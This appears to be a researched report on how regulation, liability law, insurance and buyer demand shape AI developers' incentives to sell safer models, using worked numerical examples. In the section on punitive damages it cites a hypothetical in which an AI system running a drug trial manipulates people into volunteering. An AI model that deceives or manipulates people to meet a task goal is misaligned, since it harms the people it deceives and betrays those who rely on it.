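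When the law sets suitable safety minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Each company gets half of the revenue from the other's safety work, so both would gain if both did more. Without the law, a promise to do more isn't credible, because the company that moves last would save money by breaking it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

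They prove that whenever both companies receive a share of revenue, some weak safety minimum for the firm lowers safety. The drop is larger when the provider's share is larger, but it can be small. In their worked example, where the companies renegotiate the division of revenue after the rule is announced, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49. They also simulated 49,686 games in which buyers valued performance as well as safety, and again found that a minimum for the firm lowered safety when it was set just below the unregulated level. In separate simulations, they varied the extra cost of improving safety and performance together. When the minimum applied only to the firm, the provider consistently worked on performance alone and left safety to the firm.

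### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the safety level that firms already choose has no effect, mainly because the firm makes up for any reduction by the provider. The firm has a target of 20 units, so a minimum of 15 would not affect it even if the provider did nothing. In the other model, the firm has no target and adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so every reduction by the provider lowers the final product's safety until it reaches the legal minimum. The provider can exploit a minimum only if the firm would otherwise let safety fall below it.

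This difference comes from the assumed costs and benefits. In Tsoy's model, each unit of data costs the same but adds less benefit as the total grows, so adding more eventually stops being worthwhile. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the benefit of extra safety is constant, and each company's cost depends only on how far that company moves the product.

The timing of the negotiation also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before anyone invests, so a provider that does nothing keeps its full share. In Tsoy's model, they set the fee after the provider has done its safety work. Neglecting safety makes the provider's model less valuable and lowers its fee, so it has a reason to keep investing even when a strict minimum forces the firms to do more. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the other model's simplified quadratic costs and to the fact that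 it does not directly model competition between firms or bargaining.

Backfiring seems more likely where a long-term contract fixes the provider's share of revenue and the downstream firm has little ability to repair a poor model. It seems less likely where the provider sets its price after customers have tested the model. Neither paper checks its assumptions against real contracts, so the two papers identify the facts a regulator would need but not which result is more common. If the pessimistic model is right, regulating the uses of AI but not the AI models themselves would fare worst, because it places the whole minimum safety requirement on the downstream firm.

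### Races between careful and careless developers

The supply-chain models have a single provider with no rivals. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between developers for a large prize, such as dominance of an AI market. In each round, a safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. If an unsafe developer wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

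The outcome depends on the probability of disaster. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, there are three ranges:

- Above about 78 percent, the risk is so high that safe development spreads without any outside pressure.
- Below about 33 percent, developers as a group earn more by skipping precautions, and they do so.
- Between these values, developers as a group would earn more by being safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.

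In the middle range, each developer does better by abandoning precautions while its rival keeps them, but both end up worse off if both abandon them. Suppose the probability of disaster is 50 percent, and ignore the minor costs and earnings along the way. Two safe developers share the prize and earn an average of, say, 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner but lose everything half the time, so they average 37.5 each. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one always wins, and it averages 75 even after allowing for disasters.

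In an extension of the model, safe developers can penalise unsafe ones or reward other safe ones. A penalty could be a report to the press or the authorities, or a refusal to collaborate, while a reward could be shared knowledge or staff. These incentives change the recipient's speed of development and slow down the developer that provides them. Since the government neither pays a subsidy nor imposes a fine, developers could use such incentives under neutral regulation.

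Penalties reduce unsafe development in the middle range of risk, and they can help even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. An extreme penalty of this kind stops unsafe development from spreading anywhere in that range, but only by halting both developers. Penalties that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress unsafe development in the low-risk range, where developers as a group would earn more by moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

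Rewards did not cause over-regulation in the model, but to work they have to speed up the recipient more than they slow down the giver. They also encourage free-riding, since a safe developer that accepts help without giving any does better than one that gives it. Developers that give rewards therefore remain rare, though they can help start a shift away from unsafe development. In the middle range, penalties generally worked at least as well as rewards, except where rewards slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient even more. The paper concludes that rewards are the safer choice when a technology's risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better when the risk is known to be high.

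That advice is based only on the developers' gains and losses, because a disaster in the model destroys the winner's earnings but does not harm outsiders. If a failed cybersecurity AI also shut down hospitals, society would want precautions even if the probability of disaster were much lower than 33 percent, and some of the apparent over-regulation would be justified.

### The price of computing power

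Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between improving its system's performance and making it safer. Better performance raises the developer's chance of winning, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every developer.

The effect of cheaper computing on safety depends on the "safety tax", θ, which the paper uses to measure how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer does more safety work. The paper also uses α to measure how quickly safety improves with the computing power devoted to it, and β to measure the same for performance (this β is unrelated to Tsoy's). When the developers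 are identical, a higher price for computing makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose that α and β are both one half. Four times as much computing power then doubles performance, and would also double the odds of a safe outcome if performance stayed the same. The critical value of θ is 1. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 10 percent, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety, and cheaper computing leads developers to use four times as much for both purposes. If θ is 2, the additional safety work doubles the odds but the higher performance divides them by four. The odds fall to 4.5 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises to about 18 percent. If θ is one half, the odds improve to almost 13 to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to about 7 percent.

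A price change that applies equally to every developer fits the definition of neutral regulation, but it could either improve or worsen safety because nobody knows θ for high-risk capabilities. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which safety on some benchmarks improved predictably with computing power, but they acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales than on how performance does.

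The paper's other results concern subsidies for individual developers, which are not neutral. A very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster extremely unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Subsidising the developer that fears disaster more can also backfire, because its less worried rival may cut corners to keep up. In many of the cases examined, subsidising the less worried developer was safer, because the cautious one was less willing to sacrifice safety in response.

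The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so the researchers calculated the outcome for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. The result about very large subsidies also assumes that a developer wants performance only to win. If more capable systems are valuable in themselves, a developer with no serious rivals could still neglect safety.

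### Improving a product or replacing it

Most of these results concern safety effort within one product. In both supply-chain models, the companies improve the same model in turn and never offer the buyer a safer alternative alongside it. In the computing model, each developer decides how safe to make its only system. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful, because *a* already includes the best balance between safety and usefulness. This assumption leaves out the loss of customers who want an unrestricted model, which is the part of the alignment tax that matters most to the seller of a restricted cybersecurity model.

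The model of a race between safe and unsafe developers comes closest to representing a choice between separate products, because the two kinds of developer take different routes to the same market. But their finished products differ only in when they arrive and in their risk of disaster. None of the models includes a buyer who compares a safer product with a more hazardous one and decides how much the difference is worth.

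Tsoy's formula can still be applied to such a pair. Suppose the firm with the target of 20 units could switch to a substitute that causes a quarter as many accidents with the same amount of safety data. It would need only 10 units, and its combined cost of accidents and safety data would fall from 40 to 20. The firm would switch if doing so reduced its other profits by less than 20. If the accident penalty doubled, both products would need more safety data, but the saving from switching would grow only to about 28, because the firm could offset part of the increase by making its existing product safer.

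The form of a legal minimum also matters, even when the rule applies equally to everyone. A minimum level of effort penalises the product that needs less of it, while a limit on accidents favours the product that causes fewer. If every product must have at least 15 units of safety data, the hazardous product already complies, but the substitute needs 5 more units, which raises its combined cost from 20 to about 21.7. If the law instead limits expected accident costs to 15 for every product, the substitute already complies, with accident costs of 10. The hazardous product, with accident costs of 20, needs almost 7 more units of data, which raises its combined cost from 40 to about 41.7.

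## How liability law rewards or penalises a safer design

Liability law, like a limit on accidents, can favour the safer product. It does so by making sellers pay for the harm their products cause. The size of the reward depends on which test courts apply. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the developer was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

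In the earlier invented example, the unrestricted cybersecurity model earned its developer 100 and caused 60 in harm. The restricted one earned 92, caused 10 in harm and cost 5 to develop. The table shows what the developer would gain by switching if courts traced all the harm and treated harmful products as defective.

| Legal test | Payment for unrestricted model | Payment for restricted model | Gain from switching |
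|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 60 | 10 | +37 |
| Negligence, both models count as careful | 0 | 0 | −13 |
| Negligence, only the restricted model counts as careful | 60 | 0 | +47 |
| Negligence, only the unrestricted model counts as careful | 0 | 10 | −23 |

Strict liability rewards a developer for every reduction in harm. Negligence rewards a safer design only if it brings the product up to the standard a court has set, and offers no further reward for exceeding that standard.

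It is unclear where American courts would draw the line for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil expects them to ask only whether a developer took well-established precautions. He points out that in a case about a road accident, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large car. By the same logic, a court would check whether the developer had tested its model in the usual ways, but would probably not ask whether the developer should have sold a different model.

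In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think a company could plausibly be liable under existing law if it released a model without reasonably effective safeguards and a criminal used it to write a computer worm that he could not otherwise have written. However, they found little if any case law on general-purpose models. They also note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers came to refuse requests for working attacks, the seller of an unrestricted model would therefore be much easier to sue.

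Weil would rather have courts apply strict liability, as they do to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add activities to this category, and they seldom apply strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. The limit on sold objects may be less of an obstacle for a model that stays on the developer's own machines.

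### When custom decides what counts as careful

Negligence law can also expose a seller to more liability for a safer product than for a conventional one. *Torts and innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) attributes this to the weight courts give to custom, meaning what others in the same trade usually do. Courts presume that a defendant who ignored customary precautions was negligent. They are also more likely to find a product defective if its design departs from the industry's usual one, and they judge doctors by customary care.

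In the essay's example, a doctor invents a way to stabilise the heads of accident victims that permanently injures 2 percent of them. The customary treatment costs the same and injures 5 percent. If 1,000 patients receive each treatment and each injury does $200,000 of harm, the new method does $4 million of harm and the old one $10 million. But doctors who follow custom may win every case, while those who use the new method may have to compensate every patient it injures. They would then pay an average of $4,000 in compensation per patient treated, even though the new method spares each patient an average of $6,000 of harm.

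Rules of evidence also make a new method harder to defend. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury may infer negligence from an unusual accident, and taking customary precautions makes an accident less likely to count as unusual. Many state courts exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus.

Parchomovsky and Stein think a large improvement that is cheap to develop will probably still appear. But because liability arises only once a product is in use, some inventors will patent a design and never sell it, and others will make only small improvements to the conventional one. They propose either replacing custom with a plain comparison of costs and benefits, or giving qualifying innovations the same legal status as custom.

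There is evidence that professionals follow the legal standard. In a 2015 review for Jotwell, the law professor Mark Geistfeld describes studies by Michael Frakes and others of American states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. Local surgery rates then moved towards the national rate. The studies covered a change from one custom to another, however, and did not track what happened to new treatments.

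The argument is weaker outside medicine, where a defendant who followed custom can still lose. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios at a time when few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote in that case that custom is "never" the measure of negligence. Geistfeld adds that courts can excuse a departure from custom when the circumstances differ from those the custom was made for.

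The developer of a restricted AI model is fairly safe from being faulted for departing from industry custom, because such a model usually keeps the standard safeguards and adds to them. The risk is greater for a developer that replaces them. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data and, relying on that, drop the usual filter on the model's answers. If someone then does harm that a filter would have prevented, the claimant can point to the missing precaution, which every competitor takes, even if the new model is safer overall.

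### The double effect of a reasonable alternative design

Under American product law, a safer alternative can also count against the conventional design. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. Many states require claimants to show such an alternative. Others treat it as one factor, or let claimants argue that the product was less safe than consumers expect.

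A claimant who argues that a product should have had a safer design can rarely rely on an idea on paper. They usually need an expert to show that the alternative was feasible when the maker sold the product, that it would have prevented or reduced the injury, and that it would not have cost too much or made the product much less useful. A competing product that already uses the safer design provides much of this proof. People injured by ordinary table saws made this argument after an inventor built a saw whose blade stops when it touches skin. Once such a product is on the market, every maker of the old design becomes easier to sue, which pushes the industry to adopt the safer one.

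The same rule gives an established company a reason not to invent the safer design. In the first example, the developer gained 12 by switching if it was liable for half of all harm. Suppose it also has older unrestricted models in use, and releasing a restricted one would help claimants win an extra 15 in damages for harm caused by the older models. Switching would then cost the developer 3. Selling both versions side by side would also lose it money, because the restricted version would be evidence against the unrestricted one in every new case.

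The rule helps a newcomer, which has no old products to defend and whose invention raises its rivals' costs and gives them a reason to license the design. The incentive therefore depends on who is most likely to invent the substitute. With AI, this is often the company that already sells the hazardous model, since restricting an existing model is much cheaper than building a new one. But that company can also limit its exposure by switching off old models, as long as it hosts them and has not released their weights. A saw manufacturer cannot do this with saws it has already sold.

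Evidence law reduces the legal risk of redesigning a product. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using a safety improvement made after their injury to prove that the earlier design was defective. They may still use it to show that the improvement was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. The rule doesn't cover improvements made before the injury, so if a developer releases a restricted model in March and someone misuses the old version in June, the victim can use the restricted model as evidence. Some states, including California, also admit redesigns made after the injury in strict liability cases.

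None of this applies to AI unless a court regards software as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that the most common answer seemed to be that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. Suits against chatbot companies have since tested that answer.

### The European rule on better products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the product liability rules of 1985 and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 changed it, so the new rules also cover products released on the 9th.

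Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7(3) adds that a product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product", including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. A European company that invents a safer design therefore does not automatically make its earlier one defective. For the same reason, it is under less pressure than an American company to adopt a competitor's safer design. British law similarly provides that a safer product arriving later does not by itself show a defect.

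The word "sole" leaves room to argue that a safer alternative helps show a defect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and cybersecurity requirements, and a widely used safer model may raise the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. The protection for updates is also limited. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's release, but not if the defect comes from the lack of an update that was within its control and needed to keep the product safe.

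According to the recitals in the final legislative text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and it makes no difference whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. Liability is strict, and a contract cannot exclude it. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

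- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

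Disclosure of a developer's files could show that it tested a safer, restricted version, found that it worked, and left it unreleased. Under Article 7(3), that would not establish a defect by itself, but a claimant could use it alongside other evidence. The prospect of disclosure might encourage some companies to release the safer version and others to avoid testing one.

Only natural persons can claim, but they need not be customers, so the directive covers some harm to third parties. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. If criminals use a defective AI model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient could sue the developer, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its lost income or the cost of restoring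 its records. The directive therefore gives developers no reason to prevent the damage that cybercrime does to organisations, which is much of the total. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) likewise concludes that software sold purely between businesses is largely outside the regime.

The directive exempts free and open-source software only when it is supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a program this way is not liable, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is. The directive also applies if the supplier charges for the software or takes personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. It is less clear how courts will classify a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

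A small company that makes a software component for someone else's product can agree with that product's manufacturer that the manufacturer won't pass liability back to it, which may help start-ups that sell safety software and have little money. Products already on the market, however, remain under the old rules, so it is easier to bring a claim over a safer model released in 2027 than over a hazardous one released in 2025. Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. AI companies update their products so often that this gap may close quickly.

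### National laws in Europe, Britain and the United States

EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany published its new act on 27 October and went further than the directive by letting courts order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), written the same day, reports that Austria's government had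 not yet put a bill before parliament.

The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own, but it permits some differences, including one that matters for novel designs. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany and Sweden intend to keep it. A company with a new kind of safer system is most likely to have an undiscoverable defect, so it would carry more liability risk in Finland than in Germany or Sweden.

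The directive does not cover every claim. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI under national fault-based rules, but has withdrawn it (SCL, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*). In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back. Italy has adopted its own rules in a decree in force since 30 September 2026, which gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

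Britain is considering changes close to the EU's. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals to treat software and AI systems as products, to presume a defect in some cases where proof is exceptionally difficult, and to compensate people for lost data. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to enact any changes. For claims outside product liability, a government-backed group of lawyers thinks English judges can adapt existing law to AI without new legislation, according to a summary in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

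In the United States, whether liability law rewards a safer design still depends mostly on each state's general tort law. Bills introduced in 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite directions. In the Senate, the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, which would strengthen claims based on a safer alternative design. The RISE Act would instead protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish technical documentation. This would reward documentation rather than safer design, since a hazardous model can be documented as well as a safe one. A Rhode Island bill would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to non-users, so it comes closest of these bills to making developers pay for harm to third parties.

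How much liability law rewards a safer design depends on the standard it holds developers to. In the debate over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told legislators that a company should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and that shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so best practice may not be good enough. This standard would also give a developer no reason to build anything safer than best practice requires.

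### Where liability stops working

No company can pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion. Its unrestricted model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and a restricted one would have a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The restricted model would reduce expected harm from $10 billion to $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion in either disaster, so its expected liability falls only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, entirely because a disaster is less likely. A design that made the disaster smaller but no less likely would not reduce the developer's expected liability if even the smaller disaster would bankrupt it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair.

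Most of the harm from a high-risk capability also involves a criminal misusing it. American courts generally excuse a company if it could not have foreseen the misuse. That defence looks weak for AI, since many developers have publicly warned about misuse. But courts apply foreseeability flexibly, and some have protected gun makers even where the misuse was foreseeable. Congress gave gun makers further protection in 2005. Weil argues that AI is different because developers can build safeguards into a model, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. The availability of a safer substitute is therefore part of the case for holding AI developers liable. The EU directive is stricter and does not reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party contributed to the damage, although the claimant must still show that the product was defective. It is debatable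 whether a model is defective when it does exactly what a user asks.

Victims may also struggle to prove which model was used to harm them. Someone whose bank password has been stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. If victims can trace only a tenth of the harm, a safer design saves the developer only a tenth as much in liability. Some harms, such as interference in an election, have no obvious claimant. Lawsuits are also slow, and most end in settlements that create no precedent, so courts might take many years to decide whether a restricted model is the standard that others must meet.

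Open-weight models make each of these problems worse because the developer cannot see who uses the model and users can remove its safeguards. Under the EU directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it takes on the manufacturer's liability, and the original developer can argue that the defect arose after the model left its control. A developer that hosts its model can still update it, and so remains responsible for later defects caused by its software. Publishing the weights may therefore reduce a developer's continuing liability while increasing the risk. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable for harm done with a modified open-weight model. He concedes that nobody could sue the developer for helping competitors catch up and so provoking them to release their own products too hastily.

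### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harms would be too large for a developer to pay for, so Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk in advance, when smaller accidents happen. Courts can already award *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's loss, and he would have them do so when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In his example, a system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. The developer would compensate the injured volunteers and also pay for the risk that a similar system might do something far worse.

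The extra damages needed in each case depend on how common such near misses are. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and courts can collect at most $10 billion per case from a developer or its insurer. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, an extra $1 billion in damages for each would cover the full $1 trillion. If there are only ten, the extra damages would have to be $100 billion each, more than courts could collect. Weil accepts that his scheme fails if near misses are rare, and suggests that governments might then need to approve models before release, as they do medicines. Near misses may be especially rare for biological weapons, where the first successful misuse could be the catastrophe.

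A court would also have to estimate how much risk a particular model created. The awards would favour the safer design only if the estimate were lower for a restricted model than for an unrestricted one. American constitutional law also limits such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In the drug-trial example, the compensation might be a few million dollars and the catastrophic risk worth billions, so an award covering that risk would far exceed the ratio. A legislature could define the payment differently, but judges could not easily create it.

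### Insurance that charges for risk

Insurance could make developers pay for large risks every year, without waiting for an accident. Suppose the developer worth $50 billion had to carry $200 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's costs, an accurate premium would be $4 billion for the unrestricted model (2 percent of $200 billion) and $1 billion for the restricted one (1 percent of the $100 billion disaster it could cause). Choosing the restricted model would save the developer $3 billion, compared with $0.5 billion under liability alone. An insurance requirement that applied equally to every developer would then work much like an outcome-based rule.

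But insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can make customers bear part of each loss, set premiums according to each company's risk, inspect its practices, refuse cover, and pay for research into safer technology. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds that insurers have less to contribute when accidents are small or the victims are the product's own buyers, because market pressure already encourages care. They have more to contribute on rare disasters that hurt outsiders, which companies tend to underestimate and could not pay for.

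He does not expect suitable insurance to appear by itself, because a company that would go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to buy cover for losses beyond its own assets. He therefore proposes a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through one specialised insurer that the major developers might own jointly. This insurer could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because competitors would share the benefit. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it owned alone. He thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would be worse.

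Real cases support the sceptics. Trout cites Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who collected examples of insurers that set premiums too low to win customers, failed to control moral hazard, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since argued from the experience of cybersecurity that insurance would have similar limits for AI. A single insurer would have less reason to cut prices, but its mistakes would affect the whole industry.

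For insurance to reward the safer design, premiums also have to reflect the difference in risk between the two designs. Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, but neither product has any for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers could use tests of what each model can do, but the developer of a new kind of system might still pay more at first because insurers know less about it.

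## Experiments and surveys on whether buyers pay for safety

Customers might give a developer a reason to sell a safer product even where courts and insurers give it little, by paying more for the product or by leaving a competitor that doesn't offer it. How much they would pay depends first on whom the safety protects. Customers have a selfish reason to pay for *buyer safety*, which protects the product's user. Paying for *third-party safety*, which reduces harm to other people, is closer to giving to charity.

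Suppose a buyer puts a value of γ dollars on each dollar of harm that a stranger avoids. A buyer who cares about strangers as much as about himself has a γ of 1, and one who doesn't care at all has a γ of 0. If the buyer bears the whole alignment tax, he chooses the safer product when

*B* + γ(*H* − *h*) > *t*

Here *B* is what the extra protection is worth to the buyer himself, and the other letters mean the same as before. In the first cybersecurity example, the restricted model had an alignment tax of $10 and did $25 less damage to outsiders per customer. If it gives the buyer no extra protection, he will choose it only if his γ is above 0.4. If it protects him from more than $10 of harm, he will choose it even if he doesn't care about outsiders.

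### A laboratory market with a harmful product

*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) reports the closest controlled test of a neutral regime. Participants traded in a market for real money. Sellers could make a product cheaply, which took money from a third party, or spend more to reduce that loss. Nobody had to compensate the third party.

In an invented example, the harmless version costs 4 more to make and the harmful one takes 20 from a bystander. Each switch to the harmless version would leave the group 16 better off overall but cost the buyer and seller 4 between them. People who cared only about their own earnings would never trade the harmless version.

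In Switzerland, many participants traded the harmless product despite its extra cost. It continued to sell over time and at a higher price, so buyers were paying some of that cost. This generally held when the researchers increased competition between sellers or limited what buyers knew about the products. But buyers also responded to price. They treated harmlessness as a feature worth paying for up to a point, and harmful production continued.

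Harmful production was significantly more common when the researchers ran the market in China. Participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others in tasks outside a market, so a general measure of altruism would not have predicted the difference. In both countries, people showed less concern for third parties when buying in a market than when making a comparable choice on their own. A survey that asks people how much they care about strangers may therefore overstate what they would pay in a shop to avoid harming them. In a follow-up experiment, Bartling, Valero and Weber varied buyers' incomes and found that richer buyers chose the responsible product more often.

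The experiment shows that γ can be well above zero without legal intervention. But the result carries over imperfectly to AI, because every purchase of the harmful product in the laboratory hurt somebody, whereas an honest programmer who buys the unrestricted cybersecurity model hurts nobody. The few customers who are criminals cause nearly all of the damage, which averages $30 per customer. Even a programmer who cares about strangers does almost nothing to protect them by buying the restricted version, because criminals can still buy the unrestricted one unless enough customers switch for the developer to withdraw it. The experiment is a better guide to the market for AI agents that might accidentally damage other people's systems, since the buyer's own copy would do the harm.

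### Security labels on connected devices

Shoppers can't see whether the software in a smart lock or camera is secure. Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020), in *What is security worth to consumers?*, note that manufacturers develop most such devices without security in mind, which exposes people to crime. Several groups have tested whether a label would change what people buy.

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020), participants were significantly more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, except when the label implied weak security. They would generally pay most for functionality, but with two of the labels they would pay as much for security. The Australian government's behavioural economics team, BETA (2025), also found labels promising and suggested working with a retailer to test whether they affect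 real purchases.

People who say in a survey that they would pay $20 more lose nothing if they are wrong. Researchers can get more reliable answers by letting the answers decide whether people actually buy. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI models, asked participants to bid for weekly subscriptions to four assistants. The computer then picked one assistant and compared the bid with a cost price that the participant could not influence. Under such a scheme, someone who bids $4 when the price is $3 gets the subscription and pays $3, while someone who bids $3 when the price is $4 gets nothing. Bidding more than the subscription is worth to them risks overpaying, and bidding less risks missing a price they would have accepted, so people do best to bid exactly what they think it is worth.

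In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) used similar incentives to test five security and privacy features with 180 online participants. Participants paid a significant premium for better practices. The largest premium was for cloud storage that did not identify the user, and the smallest was for a login that needed more than a password, mainly because participants found it inconvenient. They valued protection that required no effort from them. Requiring users to prove their identity before using a restricted AI model resembles the extra login step.

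Buyers probably pay these premiums mostly for their own safety. A hijacked camera can be used to spy on its owner or to attack someone else's computer, and a security label covers both. The studies therefore cannot separate *B* from γ, and a developer could not count on the same premium for a safeguard that protects only strangers.

Voluntary labels are also weak because companies that fear losing customers can leave them off, as Emami-Naeini explains in Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023). She and her colleagues recommend making the label mandatory. Such a law would give every manufacturer the same duty to disclose, but it could still favour safer products because some manufacturers would have worse things to reveal. An AI label would first need a test of third-party safety that buyers trusted.

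### What people would pay for in an AI assistant

The most detailed recent figures concern privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Six times, each user chose between two hypothetical subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price, whether staff read conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou valued removing one of these features at $5 a month if doing so attracted as many people as a $5 price cut would have.

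| Feature avoided | Average value per month | For the most sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | Little change |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $4.35 |

All three features affect the user, so the figures measure stated preferences about the buyer's own safety and convenience. About 80 percent of users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Indifference may not be the main reason, since roughly 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Users who did know had adopted more privacy tools, and knowing predicted adoption more strongly than a one-point difference in concern on a five-point scale.

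Human review is what ordinary users in Zou's survey would pay most to avoid, as the largest figure in the table shows. This could make some safeguards that protect third parties harder to sell, because a developer looking for criminals among its customers may have staff read suspicious conversations. The survey did not ask whether users would mind review less if its purpose was to prevent crime. If they wouldn't, a safeguard that relied on human review would make a product worth about $11 a month less to them.

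Trust also helps to sell AI, though perhaps not enough to change who leads the market. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI systems that carry out tasks for people, found that respondents with more trust in AI were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee. Privacy concern predicted only how much people would offer in a single payment, not whether they would pay. Zou found that people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude first 59 percent of the time. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of users and Claude for 7 percent. Claude's users rated it far more highly than non-users did, either because experience builds trust or because people choose products they already trust.

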